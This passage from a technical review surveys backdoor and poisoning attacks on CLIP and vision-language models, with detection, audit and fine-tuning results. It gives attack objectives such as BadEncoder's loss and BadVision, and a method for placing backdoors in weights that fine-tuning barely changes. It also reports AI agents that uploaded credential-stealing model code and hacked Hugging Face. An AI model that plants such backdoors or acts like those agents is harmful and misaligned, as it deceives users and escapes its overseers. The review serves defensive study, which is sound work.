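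In an invented example with $k=2$, a poisoned image is 0.9 from its second-nearest neighbour. Its two nearest neighbours are ordinary images in a crowded region, and they are 0.30 and 0.45 from their own second-nearest neighbours. The ratios are 3 and 2, so the score is 2.5. A photograph of a rare insect may also be 0.9 from its second-nearest neighbour, but if those distances for its neighbours are 0.90 and 0.75, the ratios are 1 and 1.2 and the score is 1.1.

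Huang and colleagues tested the method with $k=16$ on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, all they could still download. They measured detection mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The table gives the results for SLOF on five of their ten attacks, with the zero-shot ASR for comparison.

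| Attack | ResNet-50: ASR | ResNet-50: AUC | ViT-B/16: ASR | ViT-B/16: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, captions replaced | 100% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 97.10% | 19.0% | 71.48% |
| Second picture blended in | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
| Several triggers and targets | 74.7% | 98.74% | 36.2% | 86.16% |
| Targeted poisoning of one image | 100% | 99.96% | 100% | 98.51% |

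With ResNet-50, the detection AUC was at least 97% for all ten attacks. With ViT-B/16, it was lower for every attack. The attack that was hardest to detect with ViT-B/16 succeeded only 19% of the time, so failing to detect it matters less. The blended-picture attack is more worrying because it succeeded 95.8% of the time and the detection AUC was 88%. A simpler measure, the plain distance to the sixteenth neighbour, detected that attack much better, with an AUC of 99.68%.

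The ViT-B/16 results also complicate Carlini and Terzis's finding that larger models learn backdoors more reliably. Several of Huang and colleagues' attacks worked much less well on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 at the same poisoning rate. Carlini and Terzis had compared different sizes of one kind of network, which did not include transformers such as ViT-B/16.

Because poisoned pairs are rare, even a detector with a high AUC raises many false alarms. To catch 95% of the poisoned pairs in the first attack, SLOF with ResNet-50 also flags 0.25% of the clean data. The dataset contained about 230 poisoned pairs, so the detector would find 219 of them along with about 5,750 clean pairs. With ViT-B/16, it would flag 23% of the clean data, or more than half a million pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50, then training any model on the rest.

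Discarding clean pairs by mistake does little harm if the model performs as well without them. Huang and colleagues scored pairs with DAO, a variant of SLOF, removed the highest-scoring 10%, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. The ASR fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. For the other two, it fell from 78.7% to 9.6% when the trigger was a photo filter, and from 74.7% to 15% when there were several triggers and targets. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point, probably because many of the discarded pairs were useless for training.

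In the same comparison, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, the two training methods described earlier, failed to stop the targeted attack. The test used only one target image, but it adds to the evidence that these methods are unreliable.

Once a model has been trained, the scoring takes 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the detector and could change the training to lower the scores of the poisoned images. The detector caught these images even more easily. This was a single attempt with one trigger, so a better-designed attack might still work.

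### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison. Many of the highest-scoring images were placeholders saying that a picture was no longer available. Others were similar pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of these pairs, more than twice the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis used to plant a backdoor in a model trained on the same dataset.

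Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes had become a trigger by accident. To test this, they used a form of trigger inversion, searching for a small pattern that would move the embeddings of unrelated images towards that of the cake caption. The pattern they recovered from their own model had an attack success rate of 92.38% on ImageNet photographs in zero-shot use. When they repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model that OpenCLIP had trained on Conceptual 12M and released, the rate was 98.92%.

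Huang and colleagues say on their project page that they added the cake caption to the thousand ImageNet classes for this test and counted an attack as successful when the model chose that caption. Few users would have such a class, and the effect could be much weaker on a classifier with no cake-related labels.

Trigger inversion can also find patterns that fool a clean model, so a high ASR alone does not prove that a model has a backdoor. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice with an ordinary ImageNet class as the target, and the resulting patterns had ASRs of only 45.37% and 13.09%. But these searches started from random noise, while the search for the cake trigger started from one of the cake pictures. If the final pattern still looked like a cake, a clean model might also have chosen the cake caption. A better check would be to test the same pattern on a model trained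 without the cake pictures.

The finding is still the best evidence that a released CLIP checkpoint has learned a backdoor from web data, apparently without anyone intending it. The researchers did not fine-tune either model, so it is unknown whether the cake trigger would work after a user fine-tunes the model.

### Files that run code when loaded

An attacker may not need a backdoor to harm people who download a checkpoint. Many checkpoints are stored as pickle files, Python's own format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions can call any Python function, including one that runs system commands. An attacker can therefore make a model file run commands as soon as the user loads it, for example to steal passwords or take remote control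 of the computer.

There are two main ways to prevent this. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights, so loading a file does not run any code from it. For pickle files, PyTorch has a weights-only mode, the default since November 2024, that allows only a short list of harmless functions.

Safer alternatives have not replaced unrestricted pickle files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% of models were available only in that format. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they examined, 15.4% contained a model that the weights-only mode could not load. Some libraries turn this mode off so that their models will work.

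Counts of malicious models vary enormously with what the scanner looks for:

- The software company JFrog (2026) detected 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, a year in which users published 1.4 million new ones.
- According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the security company's scanner had raised 352,000 alerts about 51,700 models by 1 April 2025. It flags any file that can run code, whatever the code is for.
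- Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported on a scan of all 3.27 million public repositories. It found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The post is about GGUF, a format used mainly for language models.

The JFrog figure is probably the closest to the number of truly harmful files, though it is a vendor's own count. In a separate analysis, JFrog found that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning on Hugging Face marked "unsafe" were false alarms. It also found dangerous files that the scanners had missed, including one that loaded a second, malicious model from elsewhere on the hub. Some of the real cases are only demonstrations, such as a JFrog example that opens the Windows calculator.

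Hugging Face's pickle scanner relies on a blocklist of dangerous functions. The security company ReversingLabs found malicious models that got past the scanner because their pickle files were broken. Hugging Face has since added results from other scanners, including VirusTotal (2025), to its file pages.

A safe weight format protects only the weight file. A model repository can also contain Python code, which some users allow to run when they load the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published a fake language model in November 2026. The model's code ran before any weights were loaded and stole credentials. The same account later uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day.

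Attackers can also try to take over a name that users already trust. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that software often fetches models by name even after the original owner has deleted or transferred them. Someone who registers the old name can then supply a malicious model in its place. Leaked access tokens are another risk, since some could let a stranger replace the owner's checkpoints. In 2025, JFrog found 524 access tokens for Hugging Face in public software files, and 454 of them still worked.

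Attackers also target the hub itself. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. An intruder who could overwrite files there could change a popular checkpoint for everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The hash check described earlier would catch this only if the publisher had posted the hash somewhere else.

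Safetensors and weights-only loading do not protect against a backdoor in the weights. The backdoor is stored as ordinary weight values, which a safe format preserves exactly. If a user converts a backdoored pickle checkpoint to safetensors, the new file cannot run code, but the model will still respond to the trigger. Malware scanners will not detect the backdoor because it contains no malicious code.

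### No documented case in a major checkpoint

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used CLIP checkpoint. The birthday cake case is the closest, but it was accidental and occurred in a smaller research model. The malicious files described above all attack the user's computer rather than the model's predictions.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would have been to notice a backdoor. Let $p$ be the probability that a checkpoint has one, before considering the lack of reports, and $d$ the probability that somebody would have found and reported it by now. If there is no report, the probability becomes

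$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The absence of a report lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.1% if researchers would find nine out of ten backdoors, but only to 0.9% if they would find one in ten.

For CLIP checkpoints, $d$ is probably low, because ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor and the hub's scanners look for code. Conceptual Captions has been open to inspection since 2018, yet no one reported its cake pictures as a possible trigger until Huang and colleagues' paper in 2025, and a deliberate attacker would try harder to hide a trigger.

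There are also better reasons to think $p$ is low. Malware works on anyone who loads the file and can benefit the attacker immediately, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the attacker can later feed the trigger to a system built on that checkpoint. This may be why the attackers caught so far have preferred malware.

Outsiders can investigate some checkpoints much more thoroughly than others. LAION has published the lists of image links used to build its training data, so anyone with enough computing power can download the images that are still online and search them for outliers. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the original CLIP models. Even a clean dataset would not rule out a backdoor, because someone could have altered the weights after training.

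## Experiments that plant a backdoor in a checkpoint before release

Other experimenters take the part of a checkpoint's publisher, who can alter the weights directly instead of relying on false captions.

Most experiments on this kind of attack keep the altered encoder frozen after release, so they measure how well a backdoor works when later training doesn't alter it. Many users also keep the encoder frozen, and *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes this as typical in large vision-language models and retrieval systems.

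### BadEncoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how to plant a backdoor in a general-purpose image encoder so that classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. Besides the clean encoder, the attacker needs a collection of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, which can come from a web search. The attacker does not see the user's data or interfere with the user's training.

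The attack has two aims, which are to pull triggered images towards the reference image and to keep clean embeddings where they were. Let $f_V$ be the clean image encoder, $\tilde f_V$ the altered copy, $r$ the reference image and $x\oplus b$ an ordinary image with the trigger added. With one reference image, the attacker trains $\tilde f_V$ to minimise

$$L=-\operatorname{mean}_x\cos\left(\tilde f_V(x\oplus b),\tilde f_V(r)\right)-\lambda_1\cos\left(\tilde f_V(r),f_V(r)\right)-\lambda_2\operatorname{mean}_x\cos\left(\tilde f_V(x),f_V(x)\right)$$

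The term without a $\lambda$ pulls the embeddings of triggered images toward that of the reference image. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the reference image's embedding where the clean encoder put it, and the $\lambda_2$ term does the same for ordinary images. Without the $\lambda_1$ term, the reference and triggered embeddings could move together to a region that the user's classifier does not associate with the target class.

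Jia and colleagues tested this on a small encoder of their own. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7% with all the terms, 59% without the $\lambda_1$ term and 9% without the $\lambda_2$ term. Removing the $\lambda_2$ term also reduced the accuracy of the user's classifier from 76% to 50%, so the classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

They then attacked OpenAI's CLIP, using CIFAR-10 as their unlabelled images. They froze the altered image encoders and tested them both by training a small neural network on the image embeddings and by zero-shot classification with OpenAI's original text encoder.

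| Task | Use | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Trained classifier | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Zero-shot | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| Everyday objects (STL10) | Trained classifier | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| Everyday objects (STL10) | Zero-shot | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
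| House numbers (SVHN) | Trained classifier | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Zero-shot | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

The attack worked almost every time and lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. The zero-shot result for house numbers is the least informative, because clean CLIP was hardly better than guessing at that task and already gave the attacker's label to more than half of the triggered images. The zero-shot result for traffic signs is stronger evidence, because the clean encoder gave the target label to only 2% of triggered images. In that test, moving triggered images close to one photograph of a stop sign also moved them close to the words "stop sign", even though the text encoder was unchanged.

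BadEncoder's main weakness is that the user's classifier has to label the reference image correctly. When Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks on their small encoder, one gave an attack success rate of 99.7%, but the others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier mislabelled them. Using all three photographs together gave 99.2%. An attacker who cannot see the user's classifier can therefore use several reference images, and only one of them has to work.

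A single altered encoder can also carry several backdoors, so someone who publishes a checkpoint could use it to target several groups of users. Jia and colleagues planted three backdoors in their small encoder, each with its own trigger and aimed at a different task, and all three succeeded at least 93% of the time.

### LLaVA with a backdoored image encoder

A backdoor in a large vision-language model can make it fluently describe something that is not in the picture, whereas a backdoored classifier can only choose a wrong label from a fixed list. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5, which keeps its large CLIP image encoder frozen while the rest of the system learns. The attack, BadVision, changes only that encoder, and the attacker does not need to know which language model will use it or for what task.

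Controlling a description is harder than controlling a label. A classifier usually takes one embedding of a few hundred numbers, while LLaVA's language model takes the encoder's internal values for the whole image, which can be more than 40,000 numbers. Liu and Zhang tried two attacks designed to change labels, Carlini and Terzis's poisoning attack and Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, on two smaller CLIP models. Neither attack raised the average similarity between triggered images and a chosen target picture by more than about 0.03.

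BadVision has the same two aims as BadEncoder, but its target is one particular picture rather than a class. The trigger is a universal perturbation, a single faint change that the attacker can add to any image. Liu and Zhang first computed a perturbation that moved the clean encoder's representations of images partway towards that of the target picture, so that planting the backdoor took smaller changes to the weights. They also added a term to the objective to make the backdoor harder to detect.

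The targeted attack counted as a success when LLaVA's caption for a triggered image described the main content of the target picture. It succeeded on 100% of images from each of five datasets. The encoder was already somewhat vulnerable without the backdoor, since a universal perturbation succeeded against the unaltered version between 10% and 53% of the time, or 25% on average.

Without the trigger, LLaVA worked nearly as well as before. Its caption score on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, fell from 91.2 to 86.6, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, fell from 78.5% to 78.4%. With the trigger, the caption score was 1.6 and the question accuracy was 35.1%. The 35.1% overstates how well LLaVA could answer questions, because more than a third of the questions in VQAv2 and a similar set were yes-or-no questions, which LLaVA got right 54% of the time, about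 what guessing would achieve. It got less than 15% of the open-ended questions right.

Liu and Zhang also built an untargeted version, which pushes the embeddings of triggered images away from their normal positions without steering them toward any particular image. The caption scores in the table are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches human-written captions for the same image.

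| Benchmark | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder, no trigger | Backdoored encoder, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 83.4 | 0.4 |
| GQA questions | 62.3% | 62.4% | 0.3% |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5% | 77.6% | 0.5% |

Random answers to the yes-or-no questions alone would score much higher than 0.5%. LLaVA had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Liu and Zhang's examples include the reply "The word or phrase" to a question about traffic lights, and a string of repeated letters. A person would notice that something was wrong with such output, but an automated system might not. The targeted attack is harder to notice because its false descriptions are fluent.

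The backdoor does not depend on the language model. Liu and Zhang moved the encoder from a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters to one with 13 billion, and the targeted attack still succeeded every time with no further work. It also succeeded about 94% of the time after they fine-tuned the encoder on 30,000 clean photographs. They acknowledge that the ordinary processing images undergo when they spread online could destroy the trigger, so an attacker who can only post pictures on the web might succeed much less often.

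In the same tests, BadEncoder succeeded only about 2% of the time against LLaVA, and the caption score on COCO fell to 3.5 even without a trigger. These results do not fit well with Jia and colleagues' results on CLIP. The embeddings of clean images had an average similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, so Liu and Zhang's version of the attack had failed to preserve them. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal function. Their training may also have suited LLaVA's encoder badly, since BadEncoder succeeded at least 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4, which has a different image encoder. The 2% figure is therefore weak evidence that BadEncoder is harmless to large vision-language models.

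### A backdoor in the prompt

An attacker can also leave the checkpoint alone and tamper with the adaptation. In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) considered a customer who pays another company to do the prompt learning. Both encoders stay as OpenAI released them, and the company plants the backdoor in the small part that prompt learning adds. Checking the checkpoint's hash would not reveal the backdoor, because the checkpoint is genuine. Users who do their own prompt learning do not face this risk.

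Prompt learning often produces one set of vectors that serves for every image. Bai et al.'s BadCLIP uses a small network that takes the embedding of each image and generates a prompt specially for it. The description of class $k$ therefore depends on the image, and the zero-shot formula becomes

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_k(x))}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{s(x,t_m(x))}}$$

where $t_k(x)$ is the description of class $k$ generated for image $x$. When someone adds the trigger to an image, the image's own embedding changes and so do the class descriptions it is compared with. The attacker trains the network and the trigger together, so that clean images get their correct labels and triggered images get the target class.

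Bai et al.'s BadCLIP needs far less data than BadEncoder, using only 16 labelled images per class. It reached an attack success rate of 98.6% on STL10, a dataset of everyday objects. BadEncoder did slightly better with 50,000 extra images, but its success rate fell to 17.4% with 1,000.

Across 11 datasets, the attack success rate averaged 99.5% on the classes used in training and 99.0% on unseen classes. The image-specific prompts matter most for unseen classes. When Bai and colleagues planted a backdoor in a fixed prompt instead, the rate was 95.3% on the training classes but only 2.2% on unseen ones.

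The backdoored prompts also raised accuracy on the training classes to 79.6%, from 69.3% for CLIP with hand-written prompts, so a customer would have good reason to be satisfied. Accuracy on new classes fell from 74.2% to 69.9%, but some benign prompt-learning methods also lose accuracy on new classes, so the drop would not reveal the attack.

Bai and colleagues also trained the prompts on ImageNet and tested them on ten other datasets, where the ASR averaged 99.98%. The target was still an ImageNet class, even when the images showed aircraft or textures. A real aircraft classifier would probably not have that class among its labels, so the result is stronger evidence that the trigger works on unfamiliar images than that the attack would succeed against an unfamiliar task.

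### One checkpoint in several uses

These experimenters mostly tested each backdoor in the use they had designed it for. The audit by Xiang and colleagues described earlier, DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), also covered other uses. It reproduced five attacks, all starting from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 weights: BadEncoder, Carlini and Terzis's poisoning, Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, Bai et al.'s BadCLIP, and ToxicTextCLIP.

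For each use, Xiang and colleagues specified which of CLIP's outputs the system takes, how the trigger can enter the system and what counts as a successful attack. If the trigger could not enter, or the attacker's goal made no sense for that use, they recorded "not applicable" instead of zero. For example, a text trigger cannot affect a system that never runs the text encoder. Counting such cases as failed attacks would make a checkpoint look safer than it is.

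| Backdoored checkpoint | Zero-shot image classification | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| Liang et al.'s BadCLIP | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Carlini and Terzis's poisoning | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | not applicable | 0.09% |
| Bai et al.'s BadCLIP | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% |

Of the attacks mentioned earlier, three work in classification but not in retrieval: BadEncoder, Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, and Carlini and Terzis's poisoning attack. ToxicTextCLIP and Bai et al.'s BadCLIP did no better in zero-shot classification than the 10% expected from a clean model.

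Zero-shot classification and retrieval use the same image–text scores, so a triggered image that scores highly with the word "airplane" in classification should also do so in retrieval. Xiang and colleagues describe their retrieval test only in general terms and do not make clear whether the images carried the trigger. If the images had no trigger, the near-zero retrieval figures mean that a visual backdoor does not affect searches over ordinary images, as expected. An attacker who can add triggered images to the collection might still get them to appear in searches for the target class.

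The success of Bai and colleagues' attack in retrieval seems to depend on the test setup. They used triggered images as queries, kept their prompt generator in the system, and succeeded 98.3% of the time. Xiang and colleagues measured a 0.1% success rate for the same attack in standard retrieval, which has no prompt generator.

### Swapping clean and poisoned encoders

To find out which part of a checkpoint carries its backdoor, Xiang and colleagues combined clean and poisoned encoders in all four possible ways and repeated the same test on each combination. The table also includes BadTextTower, their own backdoor, which they planted in the text encoder.

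| Backdoored checkpoint | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| Liang et al.'s BadCLIP | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Carlini and Terzis's poisoning | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| BadTextTower | 0.10% | 0.10% | 99.10% | 99.10% |

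They summarised each row by the share of the effect that the poisoned image encoder produces alone. Write $a_{00}$ for the success rate with both encoders clean, $a_{10}$ with only the image encoder poisoned and $a_{11}$ with both poisoned. Then

$$\text{image encoder's share}=\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

For Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, this ratio is $(0.9993-0.0992)/(0.9994-0.0992)$, or 99.99%. A similar ratio gives the text encoder's share. For ToxicTextCLIP, $a_{11}$ and $a_{00}$ differ by only 0.0004, so the ratio would be meaningless and Xiang and colleagues did not use it.

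BadEncoder changes only the image encoder, so its backdoor has to be there. The false captions in Carlini and Terzis's attack could in principle alter either encoder, but almost all of the effect ended up in the image encoder, as their reasoning about varied captions would predict. The backdoor therefore survives even if a user replaces the downloaded text encoder with a clean one.

Bai et al.'s BadCLIP has no poisoned encoder to swap, so Xiang and colleagues instead tested it with either the prompt or the trigger removed. The attack success rate was 100% with both and about 10% with either one alone. The low rate with the trigger alone also shows that the trigger was not simply fooling the clean encoders as an adversarial example would.

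It also casts doubt on one entry in the earlier table, the 100% for Bai et al.'s BadCLIP with a classifier trained on image embeddings. Such a classifier should not inherit a backdoor, because the image encoder is clean. Xiang and colleagues describe Bai et al.'s own test as "downstream classification" with the prompt and trigger together, which is probably where the 100% comes from. That figure should not worry someone who trains a linear probe on genuine OpenAI weights.

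### A backdoor in the text encoder

Xiang and colleagues concluded that ToxicTextCLIP does not corrupt the text encoder, even though it plants false captions. Their evidence is weak, because their reproduction of the attack barely worked on its own test, and such a backdoor is unlikely to work anywhere else. In the original experiments, Yao and colleagues attacked a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder during pretraining, and their best text triggers worked almost every time. The reproduction put the attacker's target among the top five results only 7.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues raised this to 21.5% after trying eight versions with different amounts of poison and training.

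Another of their tests also left ToxicTextCLIP little room to succeed. It measured how often a trigger in the query moved the attacker's target to the top of a short list. The target was already at the top 98.5% of the time without the trigger, so the attack could have raised that rate by at most 1.5 points. Instead, the rate fell by 2.5 points. It is still unknown whether a stronger caption attack would leave a usable backdoor in the text encoder.

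BadTextTower shows that such a backdoor is at least possible when the attacker can alter the weights directly. Xiang and colleagues retrained only the text encoder, using an objective that makes a text about cars behave like one about aeroplanes when it contains the trigger. Other terms in the objective keep ordinary texts close to their original embeddings and stop the trigger from matching unrelated images.

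The results are the reverse of BadEncoder's. A classifier that used only image embeddings gave the attacker's label 0.17% of the time, and ordinary zero-shot accuracy was 98%. In systems that compare images with text, the trigger worked well:

- When the list of class descriptions included the triggered text about cars, 99.1% of aeroplane photographs matched it better than any other description.
- Xiang and colleagues ran 200 searches about cars over 5,000 COCO images. Adding the trigger raised the share with an aeroplane as the top result by 52.5 percentage points, and an aeroplane then appeared in the top five every time.
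- In another test, a clean image generator produced groups of six pictures and CLIP chose the one that best fitted the text. The share of groups in which it chose the aeroplane rose from 24.8% to 100%.

In the last of these tests, the generator was clean, and the poisoned CLIP model only ranked its output. A company could therefore use a clean generator and still give an attacker control over what its system shows.

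Some of these measures don't show which encoder contains the backdoor. As a control, Xiang and colleagues trained the same behaviour into the image encoder, and it also matched 99.1% of the aeroplane photographs. The two attacks differed when reordering a short list of candidates, where the trigger raised the target's share of first places by 96.5 percentage points for BadTextTower and 21.5 for the control. Xiang and colleagues trained BadTextTower on only one model size. They always used aeroplanes as the target, so it is unclear how well the attack would work for less distinct classes.

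The attacker also has to get the trigger into the text. An attacker who types it into a search engine affects only their own results, so the risk is greater in a system that builds its queries from text written by strangers, such as product descriptions.

The task on which an attack was tested is therefore a poor guide to who is at risk. A developer who trains a classifier on image embeddings can ignore BadTextTower but not BadEncoder, regardless of how BadEncoder performed in retrieval tests. A company that ranks pictures against typed queries could test the image encoder thoroughly, find nothing wrong and still be using a text encoder backdoored by BadTextTower.

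## Experiments on whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Most of the experiments so far kept the poisoned encoder frozen. Many users instead train all the weights on their own clean data, which might erase a backdoor before anyone can use it. This kind of training did erase the backdoor in an early test on CLIP.

### Training on labels and training on captions

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among the 3 million. Each model had a different kind of backdoor, always with "banana" as the target class. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the image encoder to classify 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 from each class. In contrastive fine-tuning, they continued training with CLIP's usual loss on 100,000 clean image–caption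 pairs.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after supervised fine-tuning | ASR after contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, captions replaced | 99.94% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Noise blended in | 99.45% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Slight warping | 99.17% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 83.58% | 0.17% | 70.12% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed all four backdoors, while contrastive fine-tuning left three of them almost intact.

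Supervised fine-tuning also moved the embeddings of triggered images closer to those of the same images without the trigger. For the blended-noise backdoor, Bansal and colleagues added the trigger to copies of 500 photographs and measured the squared distance between the embeddings of each photograph and its copy, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The average distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.71 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.4 in a model trained on clean data. Fine-tuning therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the poisoned and clean models. Because of the remaining gap, some triggered images may still get a wrong label other than "banana", an error the ASR does not count.

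Removing the backdoor required changing the encoder. When Bansal and colleagues froze the encoder with the patch backdoor and trained only a linear classifier on clean ImageNet labels, the attack success rate was still 89.81%. However, Carlini and Terzis found that linear probes do not always inherit a backdoor.

It is less clear that the labels were responsible. The supervised runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times that of the contrastive runs and more than thirty times that of the public cat-and-dog example described earlier. They could therefore change the weights much more than the contrastive runs could. When Bansal and colleagues used only 5,000 labelled images, the ASR was again zero, but the classifier's accuracy was about 13%, lower than the 19% the models achieved without fine-tuning. They suggest that the encoder had forgotten much of what it learned in pretraining, including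 the backdoor.

A user of OpenAI's weights has much more model capability to lose, and will usually fine-tune more gently. The experiment is good evidence that aggressive fine-tuning of a weak model removes ordinary backdoors. It provides less evidence about the effect of a few gentle passes over a small dataset.

### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

A short calculation explains why clean training can leave a backdoor alone. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the loss on the user's data and $L_{\text{bd}}$ the backdoor's loss, which is low when triggered images get the target class. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. Write $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{bd}}$ for the two gradients. A training step moves the weights against $g_{\text{clean}}$, by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$, and to first order this changes the backdoor's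 loss by

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}=-\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The user never computes $g_{\text{bd}}$, but it still determines what happens to the backdoor.

In an invented example, both gradients have length 2, the learning rate is 0.01, and the model gives the target class a probability of 90% on one triggered image. The backdoor's loss on that image is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

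| Gradients | $\cos\theta$ | Dot product | Change in backdoor's loss | Target probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −0.5 | −2 | +0.02 | 88.2% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Aligned | 0.5 | 2 | −0.02 | 91.8% |

If the gradients stayed opposed in this way for 100 steps, the loss would rise by 2 and the probability would fall to about 12%. With unrelated gradients, the user could train for much longer with little effect on the backdoor, at least until the terms this approximation omits added up. With aligned gradients, clean training would strengthen the backdoor.

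There is a good reason to expect the gradients to be nearly unrelated. Consider one layer with weights $W$ and input $h$. The gradient for a single example is $\delta h^{\top}$, where $\delta$ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. For a clean image and a triggered image, the dot product of the two gradients is

$$\left(\delta_{\text{clean}}\cdot\delta_{\text{bd}}\right)\left(h_{\text{clean}}\cdot h_{\text{bd}}\right)$$

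Suppose the backdoor depends on a feature that only the trigger activates. That feature is zero in $h_{\text{clean}}$, so the weights applied to it get no gradient from clean images and do not change. In real networks, features are not so neatly separated, and fine-tuning changes other layers that the backdoor also needs. But the user's data contains no triggers, so the training loss never directly penalizes the model's response to them.

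This also fits the failure of contrastive fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used the same loss as the original training and clean pairs from the dataset the models had already trained on, so the models had little new to learn and their weights probably changed little.

### Backdoors in weights that hardly move

The dot product above is a sum over all the weights, so it can be split into one term for each part of the model:

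$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx-\eta\sum_{i}g_{\text{bd},i}\cdot g_{\text{clean},i}$$

If fine-tuning barely changes part $i$, its term is close to zero regardless of the angle between the gradients. An attacker could therefore put the backdoor in the parts that users' fine-tuning usually changes very little.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested the idea on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The image encoder and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the robot's movements. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the rest.

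They then fine-tuned the poisoned model, as a user would, on clean demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Afterwards, the average ASR was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack called BadVLA. On a real robot arm, the figures were 79.8% and 36.6%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages BadVLA, because its designers assumed that the attacker could influence the user's fine-tuning.

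ASR has an unusual meaning in these tests. Zhou and colleagues calculated it from how often the robot completed its task:

$$\text{ASR}=\left(1-\frac{\text{success with trigger, attacked model}}{\text{success with trigger, clean model}}\right)\times\frac{\text{success without trigger, attacked model}}{\text{success without trigger, clean model}}$$

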